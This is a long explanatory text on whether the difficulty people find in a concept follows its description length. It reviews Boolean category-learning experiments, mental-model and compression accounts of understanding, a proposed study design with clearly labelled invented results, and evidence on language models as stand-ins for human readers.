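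## Does human difficulty follow description length after all?

Surprisal matches reading times best when the language model assigns low probability to the same words that readers don't expect. Some psychologists claim more broadly that people find something hard to grasp when its description in the mind's own language is long. If they are right, effort does follow description length after all, and the mismatches described so far arise because researchers measured length in English words or program symbols, which are the wrong units.

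### Simplicity as a principle of thought

Chater and Vitányi (2003), in *Simplicity*, start from the problem that any set of observations fits infinitely many patterns. After black, white, black, white, most people expect black, although any colour could come next. Chater and Vitányi revive an idea of the physicist Ernst Mach, that the mind prefers the pattern that lets it reconstruct the data from the shortest description. They cite evidence that people detect simple patterns more easily in noise, and that people remember something better the more structure they find in it.

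They also name two obstacles to testing the idea. First, its predictions depend on how the mind represents things, and psychologists disagree about how it does. Second, people may prefer the shortest description but fail to find it. For example, someone who sees only model A's answers for the numbers up to 50 is very unlikely to think of the halve-or-triple rule.

These obstacles also make the idea hard to refute. If people struggle with something that has a short description, defenders of the idea can reply that the mind uses a different language or that people missed the description. A fair test has to fix the language in advance and use patterns that people have a reasonable chance of finding.

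### Six ways to divide eight objects

Experiments on learning categories come close to such a test. In 1961, the psychologists Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins used objects with three features, each with two values. For example, blocks could be black or white, square or triangular, and large or small, which makes eight blocks. Each category contains four of the eight. There are 70 such categories, but they fall into only six types if it doesn't matter which feature plays which role.

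| Type | Example of a category | Difficulty for people |
|---|---|---|
| I | Black blocks | Easiest |
| II | Black squares and white triangles | Second |
| III | Large black blocks and small squares | About equal to IV and V |
| IV | Blocks with at least two of: black, square, large | About equal to III and V |
| V | Black blocks except the small triangle, plus the small white triangle | About equal to III and IV |
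| VI | Blocks with exactly one or all three of: black, square, large | Hardest |

In *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning*, Feldman (2000) proposed that this order follows the length of the shortest logical formula for each type. The formulas use only "and", "or" and "not", and their length is counted in literals, which are mentions of a feature or its negation. Listing all four blocks in a category takes 12 literals, three for each block. The shortest formula for Type I is "black", which has one literal, and the shortest for Type II is "(black and square) or (not black and not square)", which has four. Feldman's lengths for the six types were 1, 4, 6, 6, 6 and 10, which matches the order of difficulty exactly.

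Feldman then tested 41 types of category with three or four features, using pictures of amoebas whose nuclei varied in shape, size, shading and number. Each of the 215 participants saw all the members and non-members of a category on one screen for 10 to 20 seconds, then classified every amoeba from memory. Accuracy fell as the formulas got longer. People also did better when there were fewer members than non-members, although swapping the two groups doesn't change the length of the formula.

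Together, formula length and this group-size effect explained 50% of the variation in average accuracy. *The acquisition of Boolean concepts* (Goodwin and Johnson-Laird, 2013) attributes almost 20 of those percentage points to the group-size effect, so formula length explains only about 30%. Feldman acknowledged that much of the variation remained unexplained.

Chater (2000), in *The logic of human learning*, called this an important result in a restricted domain and asked how far it would generalise. Fass and Feldman (2002), in *Categorization Under Complexity*, went beyond logical formulas by applying minimum description length to categories defined on two dimensions. They report that it accounted well for how people learned both regular and highly irregular categories.

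Participants in Feldman's experiment did not receive a description of the category, so the results, like those of Popowski and colleagues, show how hard a rule is to discover, not how hard it is to follow.

### Which symbols are basic?

Vigo (2006), in *A Note on the Complexity of Boolean Concepts*, found shorter formulas than Feldman's for some of the six types. The new lengths no longer predict the order of difficulty, which Feldman's had matched exactly. Feldman had used approximate techniques because no practical method finds the shortest formula in every case. Type III, for example, can be written as "(large and black) or (not large and square)", which has only four literals, the same number as type II, which people find easier.

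The choice of symbols causes a larger problem. Goodwin and Johnson-Laird see no good reason to allow "and", "or" and "not" but leave out "exclusive or", which means that one of two things is true but not both. With that symbol, type VI, the hardest type, becomes "black, exclusive or square, exclusive or large". This formula has three literals and is shorter than the formulas for types III and IV.

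| Type | Feldman's formula | Shortest with "and", "or", "not" | Shortest with "exclusive or" added | Mental models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| II | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| III | 6 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| IV | 6 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| V | 6 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| VI | 10 | 10 | 3 | 4 |

The invariance theorem limits how much description lengths can differ between two languages, but the limit is too loose to settle differences of a few literals. "Exclusive or" is also an ordinary concept. If a hallway light has three switches and flipping any one of them always changes it, the combinations that turn it on form a type VI category, and an electrician may see that at once.

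### Counting possibilities

The last column of the table comes from a rival theory by Goodwin and Johnson-Laird, who think people represent a category as a set of possibilities, which they call mental models. (The term is narrower here than when it means a person's whole picture of a system.) In their theory, people begin with one mental model for each member and merge two of them whenever a feature makes no difference. In type III, the large black square and the large black triangle merge into "large black", and the two small squares merge into "small square", which leaves two mental models to remember. In type VI, nothing merges, so all four remain.

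Like the corrected formulas, this count fails to separate types II and III. But it explains 57% of the variation in Feldman's full set of results, more than Feldman's original theory or two later ones. The lead is small, and Goodwin and Johnson-Laird are comparing their own theory with its competitors. They also found that adding Feldman's later measure improved the prediction, so the number of mental models doesn't fully account for difficulty.

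The two theories are also more similar than they seem. Goodwin and Johnson-Laird note that a set of mental models resembles a logical formula that lists alternatives, such as "large and black, or small and square". Counting the mental models amounts to counting the alternatives in the formula, which is a rough measure of its length.

Their better evidence concerns how people use words. In one experiment, participants worked out which positions of three switches turned on a light, and then described the rule. Only 2% of the descriptions were shortest formulas. Many used words outside the logical vocabulary, which could make a hard problem easy. Every theory predicted that one rule would be difficult, but it was easy because people could say that the switches were "all on or all off". This is evidence against using formula length to predict difficulty, but not against the general idea that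 short descriptions are easier, because "all on or all off" is short.

A second finding is harder to explain by length. Participants read the description "It's red and it's square, or else it's red" and listed what it covered. Most mistakenly included red squares. "Or else" here means that exactly one part is true, and a red square makes both true, so the description covers only red things that aren't square. A count of words or literals would not predict this mistake. Goodwin and Johnson-Laird attribute it to people imagining what makes each part true and neglecting what has to be false.

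All these comparisons use averages over many people. Kettner, Heinrich and colleagues (2022), in *Reverse-Engineering of Boolean Concepts*, tested whether the theories also work for individuals, using 28 students' answers to nine problems about switches. For each student, they chose the level of difficulty at which the student would start to fail, then counted how many of the student's right and wrong answers each theory reproduced. The theory based on mental models reproduced 87.6% of the answers, and the one based on shortest formulas reproduced 84.5%. Assuming that every student gets every problem right reproduced 82.5%, and the best theory was not significantly better than that. The students made so few mistakes that the data could hardly have shown one theory to be clearly better than the others.

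### Inferring the mind's language

Researchers can try to infer the basic symbols of the mind's language from what people find hard. In *The Logical Primitives of Thought*, Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2016) taught 1,596 people online the meaning of an invented word, "wudsy". Participants saw a set of up to five coloured shapes, said which were wudsy, and saw the right answers before the next set. There were 108 possible meanings, from "blue" to "exactly one other element is the same colour".

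For example, "circle or blue" and "circle or blue, but not both" are equally short in a language with "exclusive or" as a basic symbol, but the second is longer in a language without it. Participants found the second harder, which counts against the first language. Raw accuracy is a poor measure of difficulty, though, because guessing works better for some meanings than for others.

Piantadosi and colleagues therefore built a model of a learner, extending one by Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2008). The learner considers many possible rules, at first favouring those that are short in a given language, then shifting towards those that fit the examples. Each symbol has its own probability, so a rule made of rare symbols starts out less likely, much as rare words take more bits. The researchers adjusted these probabilities to match people's answers to one sequence of examples for each meaning,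 then predicted other people's answers to a second sequence.

The results below are for the meanings that "and", "or" and "not" can express. The first column of percentages covers people's answers for each object, and the second covers the average difficulty of each meaning.

| Learner's language | Variation in answers explained | Variation in difficulty explained |
|---|---|---|
| "And", "or", "not", "implies", "if and only if" | 88% | 60% |
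| "And", "or", "not" | 87% | 70% |
| "Not both" as the only symbol | 84% | 61% |
| The first language, without a preference for short rules | 77% | 6% |
| No rules, only similarity to earlier examples | 55% | 15% |

Without its preference for short rules, the learner could barely predict which meanings people would find difficult. This is the best evidence in this line of research that description length in some language matters to human difficulty.

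The evidence for any particular language is much weaker. The richest language scored best on the researchers' main measure, but a statistical test could not distinguish it from a language with only "and", "or" and "not", which predicted average difficulty better. The second sequence also tested the same meanings as the first, so the experiment doesn't show how well a fitted language would predict the difficulty of new meanings.

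### What fitting the language gives up

Fitting a language to people's behaviour can make description length agree with difficulty, but some of that agreement comes from the fitting. Suppose that each literal adds 1 to a formula's length and each "exclusive or" adds an extra 1.5. The shortest formulas for types I to VI then have lengths of 1, 3.5, 4, 5, 4.5 and 6. Types III, IV and V are close together, between types II and VI, so the lengths follow the order of difficulty people show.

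Someone chose the penalty of 1.5 to fit the known order of difficulty, so the six types can't confirm it, even though description length now matches that order. Any penalty between 1 and 2 gives the right order, while a penalty of 0 gives type VI a shorter description than type III. A real test would apply the same penalty to other categories and other people, where the predicted order could turn out to be wrong.

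If it succeeded, researchers could predict difficulty without testing every new model on people. But the length would then summarize earlier measurements of people, like the formula for equations, whose weights came from 334 people's answers. It could no longer serve as an independent definition of simplicity to compare with effort, because its units would already be based on effort.

Expertise makes the problem worse because, as Piantadosi and colleagues point out, adults' basic symbols may include ones they learned earlier in life. An electrician who knows about hallway switches and a colleague who doesn't would then have different languages, and type VI would have a different length in each. The fitted language describes an average, which may not match anyone. Individual participants often seemed to grasp a rule suddenly and then answered almost perfectly, while the group's average rose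 gradually. Measuring one person's language would take far more answers than the nine per student that Kettner and colleagues had.

A language fitted to a group, such as nurses who use the same points card, would be more practical. Description length in that language would still not include the work of applying a rule, such as running model A from 27.

### Understanding as predictive compression

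The mathematician Gregory Chaitin, one of the inventors of Kolmogorov complexity, declared that "comprehension is compression". In the philosophy paper *Why We Care About Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) explain why this is tempting but wrong as a definition. In their example, Kepler condensed two decades of observations of the planets into three laws. A stenographer could also have shortened the records by rewriting them in shorthand, but would have learned nothing about the planets, and the shorthand wouldn't help anyone predict where Venus will be next month, as Kepler's laws do.

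For Queloz and Beckmann, to understand something is to have a mental model of how its parts are related, which makes it possible to predict what will happen. Compression follows because there is no need to store what one can predict. They call it the "representational shadow" of understanding. People form mental models, they suggest, by trying to minimise

L(D|M) + λL(M)

This is two-part minimum description length with a mental model as M, except that λ sets how much weight a person puts on simplicity.

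The paper mainly adds a reason why people want λ to be high. A mental model has to fit in memory, but people also use their understanding to earn trust and to teach. A doctor who can explain a diagnosis in a few sentences seems more reliable than one who can't, and a teacher needs principles that students can take in. Neural networks trained only to predict are under no such pressure, so Queloz and Beckmann expect them to develop "opaque understanding", which predicts well but is too complicated to communicate.

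They also show why a smaller vocabulary can lengthen almost everything people want to say. Logicians can define every logical connective with the single symbol "not both", but "A or B", which mentions two letters, then needs four letters, and "A if and only if B" needs twelve in their version. Piantadosi and colleagues' results fit this argument, since the language with only "not both" predicted people's answers less well than the richer languages did.

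Queloz and Beckmann report no experiments and do not say how to measure λ for a person. They also use L(M) as a single measure of several things, because they expect a short mental model to be easy to store, use, demonstrate and teach. Model A, however, is easy to store and teach but hard to use.

To find out whether someone understands, Queloz and Beckmann would ask the person to explain the principle, predict new cases, deal with unusually hard ones and say what would happen if something were different. They would not measure length, but they would look for a pattern in the mistakes. The nurse who thinks a recent fall is always enough for a yes makes only one mistake, but it shows what the nurse's mental model is missing.

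## How could one study compare the two definitions?

In most experiments with people, the models with longer descriptions also take more work to use, so either difference could explain, for example, why people predicted the eight-feature model of apartment prices less well than the two-feature one. A study comparing the two definitions has to vary length and work separately. The design below is a proposal that nobody has run, and its sample sizes, times and results are illustrative.

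Researchers can set a standard of understanding in advance, measure how much effort people need to reach it, and test which better predicts that effort, the length of the model's description or a load calculated from its steps and interacting elements. Comparing length with measured effort directly would be circular, because one of the definitions already defines a simple model as one that people can understand with little effort.

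### Varying length and steps separately

A version of model A, the halve-or-triple rule, fits in 26 words: "Halve the number if it is even, otherwise triple it and add one. Repeat. Answer yes if it takes more than 15 steps to reach 1." A reader never needs more than 15 steps. Changing the limit to 5 cuts this maximum to a third, but the description is still 26 words long.

Model B, the lookup table, allows the opposite change, because its description can grow while the reader still looks up only one item. If half of 20 items get a yes, the description is "Yes for items", the ten numbers and "otherwise no", which makes 15 words. If half of 100 items get a yes, it takes 55 words.

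| | Few steps | Many steps |
|---|---|---|
| Short description | Table with 20 items (15 words, 1 step) | Halve or triple, limit 15 (26 words, 15 steps) |
| Long description | Table with 100 items (55 words, 1 step) | Points card with 20 statements (about 100 words, 21 steps) |

The study can also vary how many elements interact in Model C, the points card. "1 for living alone and 1 for poor eyesight" and "2 for living alone but only with poor eyesight" both have nine words. Readers can score the two facts separately in the first version but have to consider them together in the second.

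Sixteen variants of each model would give 48 models. The variants should avoid falls and famous mathematics, because some participants would guess that a fall matters or recognise the Collatz rule. Lage and colleagues avoided this problem by using invented aliens and a dictionary that defined every food and drug. The points card could describe an invented animal, and the number rule could add five to odd numbers instead of tripling them and adding one.

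### Writing descriptions of equal fidelity

Three authors would describe each model independently, which gives 144 texts. With only one author per model, a confusing text could make an easy model look hard. A model's description length would be the length of the shortest text that passes a fidelity check. Longer texts that also pass would show how much padding adds to the reader's effort.

Software researchers already have a suitable check, described in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness* (Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin, 2024). The researchers had a language model describe a piece of code and rebuild it from the description, then ran tests to see whether the new code did the same job. They also measured how often the model succeeded with an empty instruction in place of the description. On one set of short programs, the model StarCoder2 rebuilt 31.7% correctly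 from its descriptions and about 11% without them, so the descriptions account for only the difference of 20.7 percentage points.

In the proposed study, someone who has never seen the model would write a program from each text. The text passes if the program gives the same output as the original model on every test input. Allamanis and colleagues used the same language model to write and to rebuild, so that a mismatch between writer and reader would not lower the score. Here the writer and the rebuilder should be different, because a writer can leave out a detail and then fill it in from habit when rebuilding. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) warns that two translations of ordinary sentences into logic can agree and both be wrong. That is less of a danger when the starting point is a model that researchers can run.

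The study should check fidelity before counting words, because fidelity and length are easy to confuse. In *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents*, Arman and Molybog (2026) applied a similar check to eleven files from a mathematics library. Files with more description per line of code were reconstructed more faithfully (correlation 0.88). But the files with the least description per line were also mostly the largest, and in a large file one faulty line could make every test fail. When Arman and Molybog held the content fixed, length made no difference. An AI agent recovered all five facts it needed from both a 38-word text and a 664-word text, and when a text contained only three of the facts, the agent recovered those three. A person would presumably take longer with the 664-word text, and the proposed study would measure how much longer.

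The researchers would measure the length of each text in words, in tokens from a named tokeniser, and in bits under a named language model, and report whether the conclusion depends on the measure. Bits are worth including because they may show where readers have difficulty. In *How do Humans and LLMs Process Confusing Code?*, Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2025) found that the places in a program that a language model rated as improbable matched the places where programmers' brain signals indicated confusion.

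### What counts as having understood

After studying a description, participants would hand it back and do four tasks, with pen and paper allowed.

Participants would first restate the model in their own words. Two graders would score each restatement from 0 (no match) to 3 (complete match), as Popowski and colleagues did for ranking algorithms. Restating is necessary because 8% of the participants in that study predicted at least 80% of the rankings correctly with a rule that matched the real one weakly or not at all.

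The researchers then ask ten yes-or-no questions. Six are about the output in a new case, and four are about whether the output would change if one fact were different. Half the correct answers should be yes, so that nobody can pass by always giving the same answer. The researchers should choose cases that expose likely misunderstandings. If they picked six of model C's 32 combinations at random, they would have an 81% chance of missing the mistake of the nurse who thinks that a fall is always enough.

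People's accuracy also depends on the type of what-if question. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked people to predict a language model's answers to altered questions. Before seeing any explanation, people were right 82% of the time when the alteration involved a word like "some" or "all", but only 36% of the time when it reversed something the original question took for granted. The proposed study therefore needs to use the same mix of alterations for every model, or the questions could make one model look harder to predict than another.

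Finally, participants would get a copy of the description with one mistake in it, such as "more than 4" instead of "4 or more", and pick the faulty line out of five. *Round-Trip Mutation Testing* (2026) suggests a source of realistic mistakes. A language model describes a program loosely and then rebuilds it, and the mistakes it makes along the way produce faulty versions. The researchers would have to check that each mistake changes at least one output.

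A participant counts as having understood if their restatement scores at least 2, they answer at least nine of the ten questions correctly, and they find the mistake. Anyone who fails can reread the description and try a new set of questions, for up to five attempts. Someone who guesses has a 1.1% chance of getting nine or more questions right, which rises to about 5% over five attempts. Requiring them to find the mistake as well lowers that chance to about 1%, without counting the restatement.

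A fixed standard also prevents people from trading accuracy for speed. Participants who have not passed after 20 minutes of study should stay in the data as "more than 20 minutes". Leaving them out would make the hardest models look easier, because only the quickest learners would remain.

### Learning a model and using it once

The study would need to measure learning a model separately from using it once. Learning time is how long someone studies the description before passing the test, excluding time spent on the questions. The time to use a model once is how long a newcomer takes to read the description and work out one case correctly with the description still in view. Participants would also rate their mental effort, and some would respond to a vibrating motor while they worked.

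Suppose that 240 people take part, half of them with programming experience. Each person learns three models and uses three others once, so each model has 15 learners and 15 users. Four of the models might give these invented results:

| Model | Words | Most steps | Time to learn | Time to use once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table with 20 items | 15 | 1 | 5 minutes | 5 seconds |
| Halve or triple, limit 15 | 26 | 15 | 1 minute | 80 seconds |
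| Points card, five statements | 35 | 6 | 2 minutes | 20 seconds |
| Table with 100 items | 55 | 1 | Over 20 minutes | 8 seconds |

A rank correlation is 1 if two orders are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Word count has a rank correlation of only 0.2 with the time to use a model and 0.4 with the time to learn it. The number of steps has a rank correlation of 0.95 with the time to use a model and −0.95 with the time to learn it.

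If the full study gave results like these, steps would be the better guide to working out one case, and length would be the better guide to learning the model. Steps would be expected to predict working time, since carrying out more of them takes longer. Their failure to predict learning time would be more informative. Length would also put the learning times in the wrong order, because the 20-item table has the shortest description but takes longer to learn than the rule or the card. A reader has to memorise ten unrelated numbers for the table, but only about four things for the rule (halve, triple, add one and the limit) and six for the card (five scores and a threshold). Counting the separate things to remember would put all four learning times in the right order.

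Four models are too few to establish any of this. They can be ordered in only 24 ways, so a meaningless measure would have a 1 in 24 chance of putting them in the same order as the learning times.

### The analysis

With all 48 models, the researchers could fit a mixed-effects regression, once for learning and once for using:

log T = b₀ + b₁ log L + b₂ log S + b₃ I + b₄ X + u + v + e

T is the time one person takes with one model, L is the model's length, S is the number of steps, and I is the number of interacting elements for people with that person's schemas. X is 1 for people with programming experience and 0 for others. If b₁ is 0.5, doubling the length multiplies the time by 2^0.5, or about 1.4. The other letters are random effects. u allows for some people being slower than others, v for some models being harder than expected from their length, steps and elements, and e for everything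 else. Another random effect, for the text, would allow for some authors writing better than others. The regression for learning also has to account for times known only as "more than 20 minutes".

The regression should include length even if effort mostly depends on something else, because reading takes time. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, timed 120 people as they chose the better of two explanations for an event. The 160 problems were 19 to 70 words long, and length correlated with response time (correlation of 0.67). Arthur had to remove this effect statistically before studying how long people spent thinking.

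Researchers often leave out v, the random effect for models. Popowski and colleagues included random effects for participants and for the websites that recruited them, but not for the 25 algorithms. Their regression therefore treats 50 people who saw the same algorithm almost as if they had seen 50 different ones, which can make a result look more certain than it is.

Adding models would probably improve the study more than adding participants. Suppose that 20% of the unexplained variation in learning times comes from differences between models. The 720 learning times then contain about as much information about the effect of length as 720 / (1 + 14 × 0.2), or about 190, independent ones. Doubling the number of participants would raise this to about 210. Doubling the number of models, with the same number of participants, would raise it to about 310.

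The final comparison should test predictions for models that were not used to fit the regression. The researchers would leave out one model, fit the regression to the other 47, predict the average time for the missing one, and repeat this for every model. They would do this with length alone, with steps and interacting elements alone, and with everything together. If the predictions were typically off by a factor of 2.5 with length alone, 1.6 with steps and elements, and 1.5 with everything together, length would add very little to what steps and elements already predict.

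Even this test may be too easy, because the tables resemble one another. A harder version would fit the regression to the number rules and points cards, then predict the tables. Three families are few, so a larger study should add decision trees and equations. It could also test other predictors, such as the dimensions of understandability that Kushwaha and colleagues propose.

### Can language models stand in for the readers?

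Testing 240 people on 144 texts is expensive, whereas a language model could read all the texts in minutes. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that language models can sometimes predict which of several explanations people will do better with, but are much less reliable at predicting how hard people will find something.

The most favourable results concern rankings. In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) adapted five earlier studies of explanations and gave them to 14 language models. The language models' results had an average rank correlation of 0.65 with the human results. In the study closest to a comprehension test, people had learned to predict outcomes with one of three kinds of explanation, and eight of the 14 language models produced the same ranking of the three as people did. A random order would match one time in six, so this is a good result, although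 the language models used a synthetic dataset instead of the original.

Kenny and colleagues also work out when a ranking will survive. Two thermometers that are both wrong can still agree on which of two rooms is warmer, as long as each one's errors are similar in both rooms. In the same way, a language model can overestimate human scores and still rank two explanations correctly, provided that

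|error for explanation 1 − error for explanation 2| < |difference between the human scores|

This condition is a problem for the proposed study because a language model's errors probably depend on length. Arman and Molybog's agent did equally well with 38 words and with 664. *Enhancing Patient-Centric Communication* (2025) found that a language model simulating patients overestimated how well people understand hospital discharge summaries, especially long ones. For one long summary, 30% of people chose one of two ratings that the language model never chose. Simulated readers would make length look less important than it is.

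They can also exaggerate how much an explanation helps. In Hong and Roth's study, explanations improved two language models' predictions by about 15 and 31 percentage points on average, but people's by only 2 points, from 61% to 63%. The language models gave the same yes-or-no answers as people about 60% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The gap in improvement is large, though the gains are not exactly comparable because the human part of the study had only 28 participants and covered explanations from just one of the three models.

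Language models give poor estimates when asked directly how hard something is. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, had more than 20 models estimate the difficulty of exam questions that real students had answered. The average rank correlation with the students' results was 0.28. It was higher for mathematics (0.41) than for medicine (0.13), and GPT-5 did worse overall than the older GPT-4.1. The strongest models tended to underestimate difficulty, and telling models to imagine a weak student had inconsistent effects. Averaging the estimates for several imagined students raised the correlation to 0.35. Models released since may do better, but Li and colleagues found no steady improvement with size or reasoning ability.

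A more promising measure is the amount of text that a reasoning model writes before it answers. MIT News reported in 2025 that the problems on which reasoning models do the most processing are also the ones that take people the most time. According to Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, that research, by de Varda and colleagues, found that the correlation between model processing and human time averaged 0.57 among problems of the same type and was 0.97 across the averages for seven types. Critics objected that these models also write at length about 2 + 2, so the amount of text might reflect a habit. Hu and Wang tested two models on arithmetic and found that harder sums, such as those with more numbers to add, led to more text in 47 of 48 comparisons, which is hard to explain by habit alone.

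Some of the agreement comes from the length of the problems, though. After Arthur removed that effect, the correlations for seven reasoning models were between 0.23 and 0.55, so the amount of text the models wrote accounted for 5% to 30% of the remaining variation in people's times. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) found no general match for tasks with invented words, although one model's reasoning got longer on the items that took people longer. A reasoning model would probably write more about model A than about a table, but that would reflect the work of using the rule, not of learning it. A language model also doesn't have to memorise a table that is still in its context.

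The proposed study deliberately uses invented animals and unfamiliar rules, which creates another difficulty. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) argues that language models cannot simulate people in situations too far from their training data.

Language models are more useful for preparing the study. *ConSim* (2025) uses them to test explanations at a scale impractical with people, which helps show which human studies are worth running. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) uses them to simulate participants from different groups answering draft questions, and checks their reasoning for signs that they misread a question. In the proposed study, language models could rebuild programs from the descriptions, produce the planted mistakes and flag ambiguous questions, but the learning times would still have to come from people.
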